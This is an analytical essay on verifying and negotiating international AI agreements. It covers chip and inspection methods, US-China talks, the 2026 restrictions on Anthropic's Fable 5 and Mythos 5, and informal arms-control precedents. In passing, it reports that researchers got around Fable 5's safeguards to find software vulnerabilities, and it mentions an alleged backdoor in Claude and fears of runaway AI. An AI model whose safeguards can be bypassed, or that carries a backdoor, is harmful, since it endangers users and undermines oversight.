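*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan in this group, though it is a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review. It considers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer has accurately declared how it uses its chips, and that it has no undeclared uses or hidden data centres. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, the paper describes six largely independent methods, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

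| Method | Possible evidence | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of its work | Some features common; secure designs needed, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | Devices and methods of analysis needed |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for the computing power used | Devices and methods of analysis needed |
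| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Precedents exist; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Information from spies and intercepted communications | Precedents exist; outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

Data centres and chips are the easiest things to observe. A site with thousands of chips takes up land and draws a lot of power, and satellites can photograph it during construction. Large sites also take time to build, so a rival has a fair chance of noticing one before the operator gains much from it.

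Training runs are hard to detect from satellite images, which don't show whether the chips in a building are training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing scientific work. Inspectors could repeat parts of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They could then use power measurements to estimate whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done at the site. A developer would want proof that these checks couldn't leak its model, data or code.

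Evaluations, which test what a model can do, require that kind of access. Inspectors also have to know that the model they tested is the one the developer later uses. Even then, the test may measure the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues stress that proving a developer complied with a technical rule, such as a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities, doesn't show that the rule reduces the danger.

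A released model with millions of users leaves many public traces, but it is harder to confirm which version is running and which safeguards are switched on. Inspectors could try to reproduce a sample of answers, but the same model can give slightly different results on the same input. Baker and colleagues do not consider smaller services, and anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model without telling its developer.

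AI use inside a company, army or intelligence service is the hardest to detect. There may be no product to examine and no outside user who would notice a change. Inspectors with a full account of computing power could tell that a large group of chips was busy, but not necessarily what its owners were trying to achieve. Employees know more, but whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and states may suppress those who speak up. Such programmes would probably reveal more about American companies than about Chinese military laboratories.

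Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on staff could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that the technical methods could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Their summary sets no date for that. They propose running pilot projects with companies and safety institutes, and trying to defeat the new devices before any government relies on them. An agreement signed in 2026 would therefore depend mostly on satellite images, intelligence and people willing to talk. These may be enough to check a limit on large data centres, but they provide weak evidence about what happens inside them.

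Other researchers think engineers can largely solve the trade-off between transparency and security. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. The longer study *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make its conclusions more robust. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the team works, the study covers five families of possible agreements, and an ideal scheme would protect both sides' most important secrets. If such tools work, AI inspections could have the advantage that the missile sensor had in the 1980s. But each side would also have to trust the devices, which is difficult when a rival's company may supply them.

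Baker and colleagues warn that, without limits, inspection could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power in the inspectors' hands. A device that can switch off chips as well as monitor them would be especially dangerous, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Inspection could also help American firms sell more chips, because the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries if it could verify how buyers used them.

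### Whether AI can be counted

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, that arms control works by counting weapons and setting a maximum, and that AI is not a countable weapon. They say the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". In their view, the competition depends on chip-hours, trained models, engineers and electricity, none of which is suitable for inspections or ceilings. They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas that arose in a conversation with one of them.

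The argument works well against rules about what a model is for, but less well against limits on the computing power used to train it. Inspectors could in principle check whether a training run exceeded a certain size without deciding whether the resulting model was military or civilian. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips, since they want the United States and its allies to impose strict export controls, including on chips already in circulation. They could answer that export controls, unlike inspections, don't need Chinese cooperation.

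But the violations they describe weaken both approaches. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. A country that cannot reliably trace exported chips would also struggle to confirm that a rival had declared all the chips it holds.

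Dodge and Hochberg also object that China would cheat while American courts would make American companies comply. Good inspection would reduce that asymmetry, but only if the United States responded to what inspectors found. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not act strongly enough to stop it.

A rule based on scale is easier to check because it covers civilian and military projects alike, but that means it also restricts civilian work. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers between the world wars could have made limits on armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have done enormous harm to their economies. Similarly, a cap on all very large training runs would spare inspectors from judging intentions, but governments would lose the medical and commercial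 uses of the models it prevented.

### How falling computing needs weaken a limit

A limit on computing power is useful only while dangerous models need a lot of it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing power. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 96 days on 8,000 chips, and the computing power required halves every year. Three years later, a developer could train an equally capable model with 1,000 chips in the same time, or with 8,000 chips in 12 days.

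The smaller project might fall below a threshold meant for thousands of chips. The faster one is harder to detect, even if the threshold still covers it. Inspectors who visit monthly would see a 96-day run in progress but could easily miss a 12-day run until it was over. By then the developer would have the model, and fining the developer or even confiscating its chips would not take the model away.

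The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after reportedly spending less than $6 million on training, though such figures can leave out earlier research. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained it partly on the outputs of Western models, despite rules against this. If they are right, each advance by the leading companies can reduce the computing power their followers need. Developers can also improve a finished model by using more computing power for each answer, which a limit on training alone would not cover.

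Regulators could lower the threshold as computing needs fall, but they would then have to inspect more universities and ordinary businesses, with more secrets to protect. The supply of chips is also growing. If global AI capacity keeps increasing 3.3-fold a year, the rate Stanford HAI reports, and the computing power needed for a given model halves each year, the world could train 6.6 times as many such models each year as the year before, and almost 290 times as many after three years. Control over the chip supply may not last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the industrial advantages of the United States and its allies have a half-life of five to ten years, and expect the longer figure only with much stricter controls.

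## Why governments disagree about what to govern

Better inspection is of little use to governments that want to limit different things. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first official talks on AI, the Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, meaning systems that escape human control. According to four participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegates dismissed the danger as academic and quickly turned to US export controls.

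### Two accounts of the Geneva talks

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, thinks the US and China expected different conversations at their talks on AI. Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. But the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants, and the US delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI.

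The official Chinese summary, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), describes a constructive exchange on risks but does not mention runaway AI. It calls for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and objects to American "restrictions and repression". China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the meeting produced no joint statement.

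In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Chinese researchers at Fudan University give a reason for raising export controls in talks about safety. They treat chips as the most easily verified test of whether each side is sincere. China can count the chips that arrive much more easily than it can check a promise to develop AI safely. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

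Even an American concession can raise this suspicion. In May 2026 the United States reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to around ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none when the Fudan researchers wrote. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering.

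It is less clear whether the Chinese delegates really thought runaway AI was far-fetched. Sullivan believes they did, and says Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that AGI would transform the world and cared more about spreading today's AI through the economy. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He points out that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain about their lack of computing power, which suggests they would build more advanced models if they could.

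Events in 2026 suggest that suspicion is harder to overcome than disbelief in the risks. Evidence of dangerous models could persuade Chinese officials who doubt the danger, but American warnings about such models might only make them more suspicious if they fear a trap. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao (2026) notes that the heads of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai now discuss AGI and safety in public, and that Xi called in July for AI to remain under human control. Public statements are easy to make, so beliefs may have converged less than these imply. But distrust grew in the same months. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after an alleged backdoor in it was reported in a Chinese government database. Xiao concludes that the main obstacles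 are "less technical than political".

Despite suspicion, Biden and Xi agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons six months after Geneva, but it did not limit either country's access to chips or development of frontier models.

### Missing incentives

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht doubts that any workable arrangement would satisfy every major power, because no large AI power has much reason to propose terms that its rivals could accept. He argues that people who design AI treaties misunderstand why governments don't sign them, since they assume such an arrangement exists and only needs to be found.

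His clearest case is the United States, which can regulate most frontier developers through its own laws. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that removing a danger is worth 10 to the American government and that domestic law would achieve 8 of that. A treaty that dealt with the rest would add only 2. If the burden of inspections and limits outweighs that gain, the government should prefer domestic law alone, even if the treaty is well drafted.

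The calculation changes if foreign developers cause more of the danger. If domestic law achieved only 3, a treaty could add 7 and might be worth pursuing. Leicht's argument about the United States is therefore strongest while American companies build nearly all the most dangerous systems, but the Carnegie Endowment expects Chinese models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

China could propose an agreement itself, but Leicht thinks Washington would distrust any country that joined a Chinese-led process. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China has since launched in Shanghai, has already drawn some of this distrust. Xiao writes that some in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure AI supply chains.

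Leicht's other main argument is that governments recognise the importance of AI at different times, and their priorities change when they do. Negotiators might start with deepfakes, copyright and jobs, but years later their leaders might care about cyberattacks and military power instead. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about a fairly marginal issue. Once AI became prominent, ministers and heads of government took over from technical advisers and reopened earlier compromises, and the law nearly failed. American and Chinese negotiators would face the same changes without the EU's shared institutions to help them finish.

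Missing incentives and poor coordination are harder to tell apart than Leicht suggests. In an assurance game, a government may seem uninterested in a limit only because it doubts that its rival would comply, and better verification could reduce that doubt. Leicht acknowledges that verification technology has progressed, but doubts that governments this suspicious of each other would accept it. The Geneva talks provide some support for his view.

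Wilkinson and colleagues also argue that Washington can regulate at home and that Beijing cannot accept outside access to confidential models. They cite another of Leicht's essays, so their agreement is not fully independent. They give more weight to private control of the technology. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at $527 billion. Regulators mostly lack the computers and staff to test frontier models themselves, so they rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

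Private control also makes it harder to decide who should negotiate. An article in Just Security, written before the EU finished its AI Act, points out that international organisations give companies little room to participate directly, even though companies make many of the important decisions.

But a government with less money and expertise than a company can still give it orders. China broke up some of its largest technology companies between 2020 and 2023, according to the same article. In June 2026, the United States cut off access to two of the world's most capable AI models in a single evening.

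### Why middle powers want access

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

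The US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with it on standards for future models. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, call the restrictions the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to then. Earlier export controls had focused on the chips and tools behind AI, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

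A private letter from one US department to Anthropic was enough to interrupt services across the world. American users lost access too, so the order in which users regained it is better evidence that foreign countries are especially dependent than the shutdown itself. Some American organisations could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, while Anthropic still had to coordinate with the US government over access for foreign partners. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and some Indian government agencies had recently gained access to Mythos, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

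Middle powers depend on American chips too. A framework from the end of the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to the best chips. It put India in the second tier and treated EU countries differently from one another. Leicht takes the muted response as evidence that foreign ministries did not understand what was at stake, although some may have objected in private.

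A government that relies on another country's chips and models has reason not to offend that country. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how Britain's government promised to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting US investment. Leicht adds that middle powers usually know less about AI than the governments they would like to restrain. If middle powers propose limits, the US and Chinese governments may suspect them of trying to catch up.

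Open-weight models partly solve this problem, because a foreign government cannot switch off a copy that somebody has already downloaded. The Fudan researchers say that cheap or free Chinese models increasingly attract developers around the world. But a country that uses them still depends on foreign companies for the next version. The June shutdown therefore gave middle powers a reason to seek guaranteed access to AI, while the US government wanted more control over who could use it and the Chinese government wanted fewer American restrictions.

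### Whether agreement needs a crisis

To support their view that little will change before a crisis, Wilkinson and colleagues examine three past ones, which had very different results.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets and hit all the major economies at once. It made the G20 the main forum for economic cooperation and led to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system. It also produced Basel III, rules on how much capital banks must hold. Governments could act quickly because they broadly agreed on what had gone wrong, and because central banks and finance ministries already had the necessary powers. Poorer countries had little influence over the new rules. Basel III is an informal control internationally, because it is not a treaty and national regulators adopt it separately, but it can bind banks under domestic law.

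In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that locked users' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it by buying an internet domain name, and Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack. Britain responded by centralising its handling of cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to lead a response. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with clarifying that states should not target services such as hospitals. But they also report that UN experts had developed the relevant norms by 2015, so WannaCry could at most have reinforced them.

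COVID-19 was far more destructive. It officially killed more than 7 million people, and estimates of the full toll range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Yet governments mostly responded separately and competed for vaccines. The World Health Assembly later adopted a pandemic agreement, but Wilkinson and colleagues say that critical parts of its guidance are missing or non-binding, including those on fair access to vaccines. They blame disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts and the weakness of the World Health Organization.

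An AI disaster might make agreement harder. It could easily resemble the pandemic more than the financial crisis, because if an American or Chinese model caused it, the other government would have somebody to blame. Xiao warns that a government might mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and have little time to find out which it was.

The three cases also cannot show that a crisis is necessary, because Wilkinson and colleagues chose only crises. The 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, which they mention, fits the claim poorly, since American officials had drafted it years before other governments were ready to accept it. Leicht also expects governments to act mainly in reaction to events, but his examples include the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to prevent a danger that everyone could foresee. An undeniable danger may be enough without a crisis if the main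 governments see it the same way.

### The change in Washington after Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model provided a partial test in spring 2026. The Trump administration had let the Geneva dialogue lapse, and Sullivan says it showed little interest when he urged it to continue the talks. Then Anthropic revealed Mythos, which was so good at breaking into computer systems that the company kept it from general release. Within weeks, US officials were discussing an emergency channel with Beijing, and the Los Angeles Times attributes the reversal to alarm over Mythos in both capitals. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

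The alarm was about what Mythos could do, not about an attack that had already happened. This counts against the strongest version of the crisis claim, that governments will not talk seriously until a disaster occurs. It is consistent with the view of Wilkinson and colleagues that limited coordination is possible without a crisis. Talking required little of either government, and neither accepted a limit on its own models.

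Mythos may not have been the only cause. Trump's visit also gave officials a chance to raise the subject, and Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He wanted the talks to produce a protocol that would keep powerful models from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Rules like this suit the country in the lead, but China also has reason to keep such models from criminals. American law alone could not stop criminals from using Chinese models.

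The same fear of misuse led Washington to shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models in June. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said at the time of Trump's visit that US policymakers still gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win. In July, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported that Xi had again objected to the "overstretching" of national security. At the end of August, Xiao wrote that Beijing had still not published a clear agenda for the new dialogue, and advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before it began.

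## How informal controls hold without enforcement

Governments that distrust each other still make deals, often without a treaty. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. Governments have used them for matters of the highest importance, including settling the Cuban missile crisis.

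### Why governments avoid treaties

A treaty makes a promise more believable because a government publicly stakes its country's reputation on keeping it. Lipson argues that governments choose informal agreements when they want to avoid such a visible pledge, or the political struggle of ratification. They can also reach an informal agreement quickly and quietly, and change or abandon it later. But this makes the commitment weaker, because the other side has less reason to rely on a promise that is easy to abandon.

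Flexibility matters most when governments can't tell how long a rule will remain useful. Guzman and Meyer (2010) point out in *International Soft Law* that a government may break a rule either to exploit partners who still obey it or to push them into replacing a rule that no longer works. Informal rules make both easier, so they suit subjects where updating rules quickly is worth some extra cheating. Limits on computing power may be one such subject, because a treaty's threshold could be out of date before enough parliaments had ratified it.

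Governments may also want to keep penalties low, because retaliation usually hurts both states and damage to the violator's reputation doesn't help the victim. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a violation does 10 units of harm. Under an informal agreement, the chance of a violation is 20 per cent, and the resulting penalties do another 2 units of harm to the two sides combined. Under a treaty, the chance falls to 15 per cent, but the penalties do 8 units of harm. The expected loss is 2.4 units with the informal agreement and 2.7 with the treaty, so the two governments do better without the treaty.

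If the violation does 100 units of harm instead, the expected loss is 20.4 with the informal agreement and 16.2 with the treaty. This is a problem for the hypothesis that informal controls suit severe dangers, because the worse the danger, the more it is worth accepting other losses to prevent a few extra violations. An informal control makes sense for a severe danger mainly when a treaty is out of reach, or when governments already fear the consequences of a violation so much that a treaty would add no deterrence.

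Some treaties have no penalties either. *What's left out and why?* examines formal agreements that lack the punishment provisions its model predicts, to find out when governments leave punishment informal.

### Four ways a restraint can hold

The simplest reason to keep an informal agreement is that breaking it would hurt whoever broke it. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) interprets the 2024 Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons this way: each government wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and where to say so. The paper recommends the same approach for the new US-China dialogue, with each side adopting safety measures on their merits rather than in exchange for concessions. Such restraint can survive a rival's bad behaviour, but it can't stop a government from doing something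 it badly wants to do.

Reciprocity can lead states to follow even a treaty they never ratified. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979, but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan disliked the treaty and denied any legal duty to follow it, but said that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. Guzman and Meyer report that both sides applied its rules for several years. In June 1985 Reagan repeated the commitment even though he accused Moscow of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited. Lipson quotes him as reserving the right to respond "in a proportionate manner".

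Reciprocity depends on each side judging the other correctly, which is harder without a treaty. *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* considers a government that is willing to cooperate but faces one that always gains by cheating. In a formal negotiation, a government can show it is serious by taking on the burden of bargaining and ratification, or by accepting a commitment that would be damaging to break. Informal agreements remove these burdens, so they also remove this way of showing seriousness.

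A government can replace the signal by making a sacrifice first. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, recommends steps that require enough sacrifice and are hard enough to reverse to show genuine interest. It also advises governments to discuss such steps privately before announcing them. Mikhail Gorbachev left little time for private discussion in July 1985, when he told Reagan by letter that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests for five months, and longer if the United States stopped too. He announced the moratorium on television the next day. American officials took it for a publicity stunt and countered by inviting Soviet observers to the Nevada test site, which Moscow dismissed as a distraction. The United States never joined the moratorium, although Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to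 revive talks on testing.

A clear line can also hold an agreement together. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term focal point for an outcome that people settle on because it stands out, even if they cannot discuss it. One of his examples was poison gas in the Second World War. Both armies could recognise a limit of "no gas", while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much and where. Guzman and Meyer argue that in a pure coordination problem, any way of picking a focal point will produce compliance because nobody gains by departing from it. When somebody does gain, a clear line helps less, but it still lets both sides recognise a violation, which makes them less likely to retaliate against permitted behaviour.

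Violations are harder to identify when an understanding is vague. Lipson describes a long-standing understanding that the United States and Israel would not run covert operations against each other, although each expected the other to do some spying. Because there was no precise limit, it was hard to tell normal cheating from a serious violation.

Finally, officials and engineers can make a restraint part of their ordinary work. Once a rule is in training manuals and procedures, people follow it without deciding each time whether it is worthwhile, and someone has to give an order to stop following it. MacCarthy and Schonander want the US-China dialogue to build this sort of contact, with technical experts meeting often to compare how they test models. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), a student research project based on surveys and interviews with experts,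 finds that cooperation is most feasible in less sensitive work such as reporting incidents and agreeing on terms for risks. It describes informal diplomacy as a bridge to binding rules, not a substitute for them.

### Tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps, but said the United States would act whether or not it did. Eight days later, Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to take tactical weapons off Soviet ships. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further measures one day apart in January 1992.

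Bush had reason to hurry, because a treaty might have taken years and American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. In August, hardliners had detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, a small team of Soviet defence and foreign ministry officials worked out the response.

In 1991 and 1992, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, pledged to cut their tactical nuclear weapons. NTI, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, describes the pledges as politically but not legally binding, with no means of verification. They nevertheless led the two countries to withdraw perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, which NTI calls the deepest nuclear reductions to date. Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the whole US stockpile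 fell by half between 1990 and 1994, though some of those cuts had other causes.

Doubts about compliance have persisted. Washington alleges that Moscow has not destroyed all the weapons it promised to, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The two governments have negotiated no further reductions or transparency measures for these weapons since the early 1990s. The United States has about 230 left, while estimates for Russia start at around 1,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*. The United States also kept many warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage because civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on it, and Sokov and Potter note that Washington decided to retire them only in 2010.

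The 1991 pledges show that informal controls can produce very large cuts quickly. They are weaker evidence that such controls can resolve later suspicions of cheating when neither side has agreed to inspections.

### Encounters between warships

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships followed, crowded and sometimes hit each other. In May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Neither government wanted a captain's misjudgement to start a war.

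The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972, is a borderline case of informal control. It is legally binding, but the United States concluded it as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote, and its daily operation depends on contact between the two navies. It requires commanders to stay well clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It does not limit how many ships either country can build or prevent them from watching each other.

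The agreement needed no inspectors, because the crew affected by a violation saw it happen. Each navy reported incidents through naval attachés, officers posted to the other's capital, and delegations met every year to review them. Because naval officers handled complaints, a dangerous manoeuvre could remain a professional matter instead of becoming a diplomatic crisis.

In 1985 US Navy secretary John Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations may explain some of the early improvement, but they can't explain why the arrangement lasted through the hostility of the early 1980s. By contrast, progress in strategic arms control was often slow and depended on the state of the wider relationship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*. The navies did not prevent every clash. In 1988 Soviet ships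 deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the American ships' right to be there.

At the same Moscow summit, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a set of Basic Principles that was supposed to govern relations between the superpowers. Lipson calls the document vague and ambiguous, and says it wrongly implied that Washington accepted the Soviet view of competition in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement". Under the naval agreement, a sailor could tell whether a gun was pointing at his ship, but the two governments did not agree on what the Basic Principles permitted.

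Even routine talks depend on political permission. The United States and China have held talks on safety at sea since 1998, but Beijing suspended them in August 2022 after US House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

### Exports of chemical weapons ingredients

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and its suppliers included Western companies selling ordinary industrial chemicals. In 1985 Australia brought together a group of exporting countries to make such purchases harder. The Australia Group now has more than 40 members, including the United States, the EU countries, Japan and India, but not China or Russia.

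The Australia Group's members have no treaty obligation to one another. They agree on lists of chemicals and equipment, which they later extended to biological agents, and each member applies the lists through its own export licences. When one government refuses a sale, it tells the others, who are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale, so a buyer can't simply go to the next supplier.

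No inspector checks whether members apply the export control lists properly. Members rely on each other's refusal notices, intelligence and national customs authorities. The arrangement is informal between governments but binding on companies, which can face prosecution at home for an unlicensed export. Basel III works in a similar way for banks.

The Australia Group's results are hard to measure because nobody knows how many weapons programmes failed for lack of ingredients. Its controls also don't bind suppliers in countries outside the group, and they would not have stopped the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which obtained ingredients within Japan before its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. But refusing a sale means giving up revenue a company wanted, so the group can sometimes cite an actual sacrifice.

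### Conditions that favour informal control

These cases and theories suggest five conditions that make an informal control more likely to hold, though none of the works cited here proposes the full list.

| Condition | Nuclear reductions, 1991 | Incidents at sea, 1972 | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss from a breach | Partly; both feared losing control of warheads | Yes; a collision could sink either ship or start a war | Partly; an attack could hit members, but the seller profits |
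| Low forgone benefit | Yes; both saved money | Yes; surveillance could continue | Mixed; companies lose some sales |
| Clear line | Yes; whole classes of weapon | Mostly; named acts, but no fixed minimum distance | Yes; published lists |
| Few actors able to cross it | Yes; two governments | Yes; two navies | No; many governments and companies |
| Visible breach | Partly; destruction was hard to confirm | Yes; the other crew saw it | Seldom |

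MacCarthy and Schonander's account of the nuclear statement supports the condition of shared loss, as does Guzman and Meyer's point that coordination rules are self-enforcing. Hatz also reports the argument that the superpowers backed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. That treaty was formal, but the same interest in avoiding a shared loss could support an informal control.

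Bidgood and Revill provide the best evidence on forgone benefit. Bush faced a growing budget deficit and asked whether the military could do anything to save money. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, but he wrote this 11 days after Gorbachev announced them, so his estimate can't have persuaded Gorbachev to announce them. Soviet officials also considered eliminating all their nuclear bombers, which would have saved more, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

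Lipson's examples of ambiguous understandings support the need for a clear line, as does Bidgood and Revill's advice to spell out the scope and limits of any initiative. Bidgood and Revill also support the condition of visibility, noting that unilateral steps usually lack agreed verification, so other governments have to rely on their own means, such as satellites. Some acts are easier to monitor this way than others. An anti-satellite weapon can be hard to identify, but a test that destroys a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track. Several governments have now pledged not to conduct such tests with ground-launched missiles.

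The evidence that informal controls need a small number of actors is less direct. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the model of competing AI teams, more teams usually meant more danger. Full compliance also becomes less likely as parties are added. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all will keep to it is 90 per cent for two parties but 36 per cent for 20. The Australia Group has lasted with far more than 20 members, probably because it is still useful when one of them lets a sale through. A control on an act that could kill millions of people the first time it happened could not allow even one failure.

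Three arrangements that lasted can't prove that these conditions caused their success. Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium is a partial check. It drew a clear line, needed only two governments, and covered explosions that seismographs could usually detect. But Washington wanted to keep testing new weapons, so joining would have meant giving up a lot. This fits Bidgood and Revill's finding that other states are more likely to reciprocate when both sides are at a similar stage of modernising their forces. The case also suggests that a clear line and detectable violations are not enough if one side still wants to cross that line.

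### Whether governments gave anything up

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with many agreements because those agreements require little more than the states would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. Governments are more tempted to cheat on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger enforcement. High compliance with shallow agreements is therefore weak evidence that governments would comply with a burdensome limit without enforcement.

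Lipson distinguishes real tacit cooperation, in which each side takes a chance in the expectation that the other will too, from cases where each does only what suits it regardless of the other. In those cases, their shared expectations may be "nothing more than unilateral maximizing".

This objection is a serious problem for the five conditions. Governments would probably adopt a restraint on their own if it gave up little benefit and prevented a large shared loss. The conditions may therefore identify agreements that last because they change very little about what governments do.

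The assurance game offers a partial answer, because what a government would do anyway depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that restraint serves a government's interests better than racing once its rival is at least 29 per cent likely to hold back. A government that puts that chance at 20 per cent will race. If a leaders' statement raises its estimate to 40 per cent, it will hold back. The government follows its own interests both times, but the statement changes what it does.

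To tell real restraint from an empty pledge, researchers need to know what each government planned before the agreement. In 1991 Bush was ready to make his cuts without any Soviet response, so most of the American cuts would probably have happened anyway. The Soviet cuts are better evidence of influence. According to Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, many senior officials doubted that Bush's offer was genuine and had to be persuaded to respond positively. Gorbachev's list also followed Bush's closely. Without the American announcement, the Soviet Union might still have cut its arsenal to save money, but it probably would not have cut those particular weapons that week.

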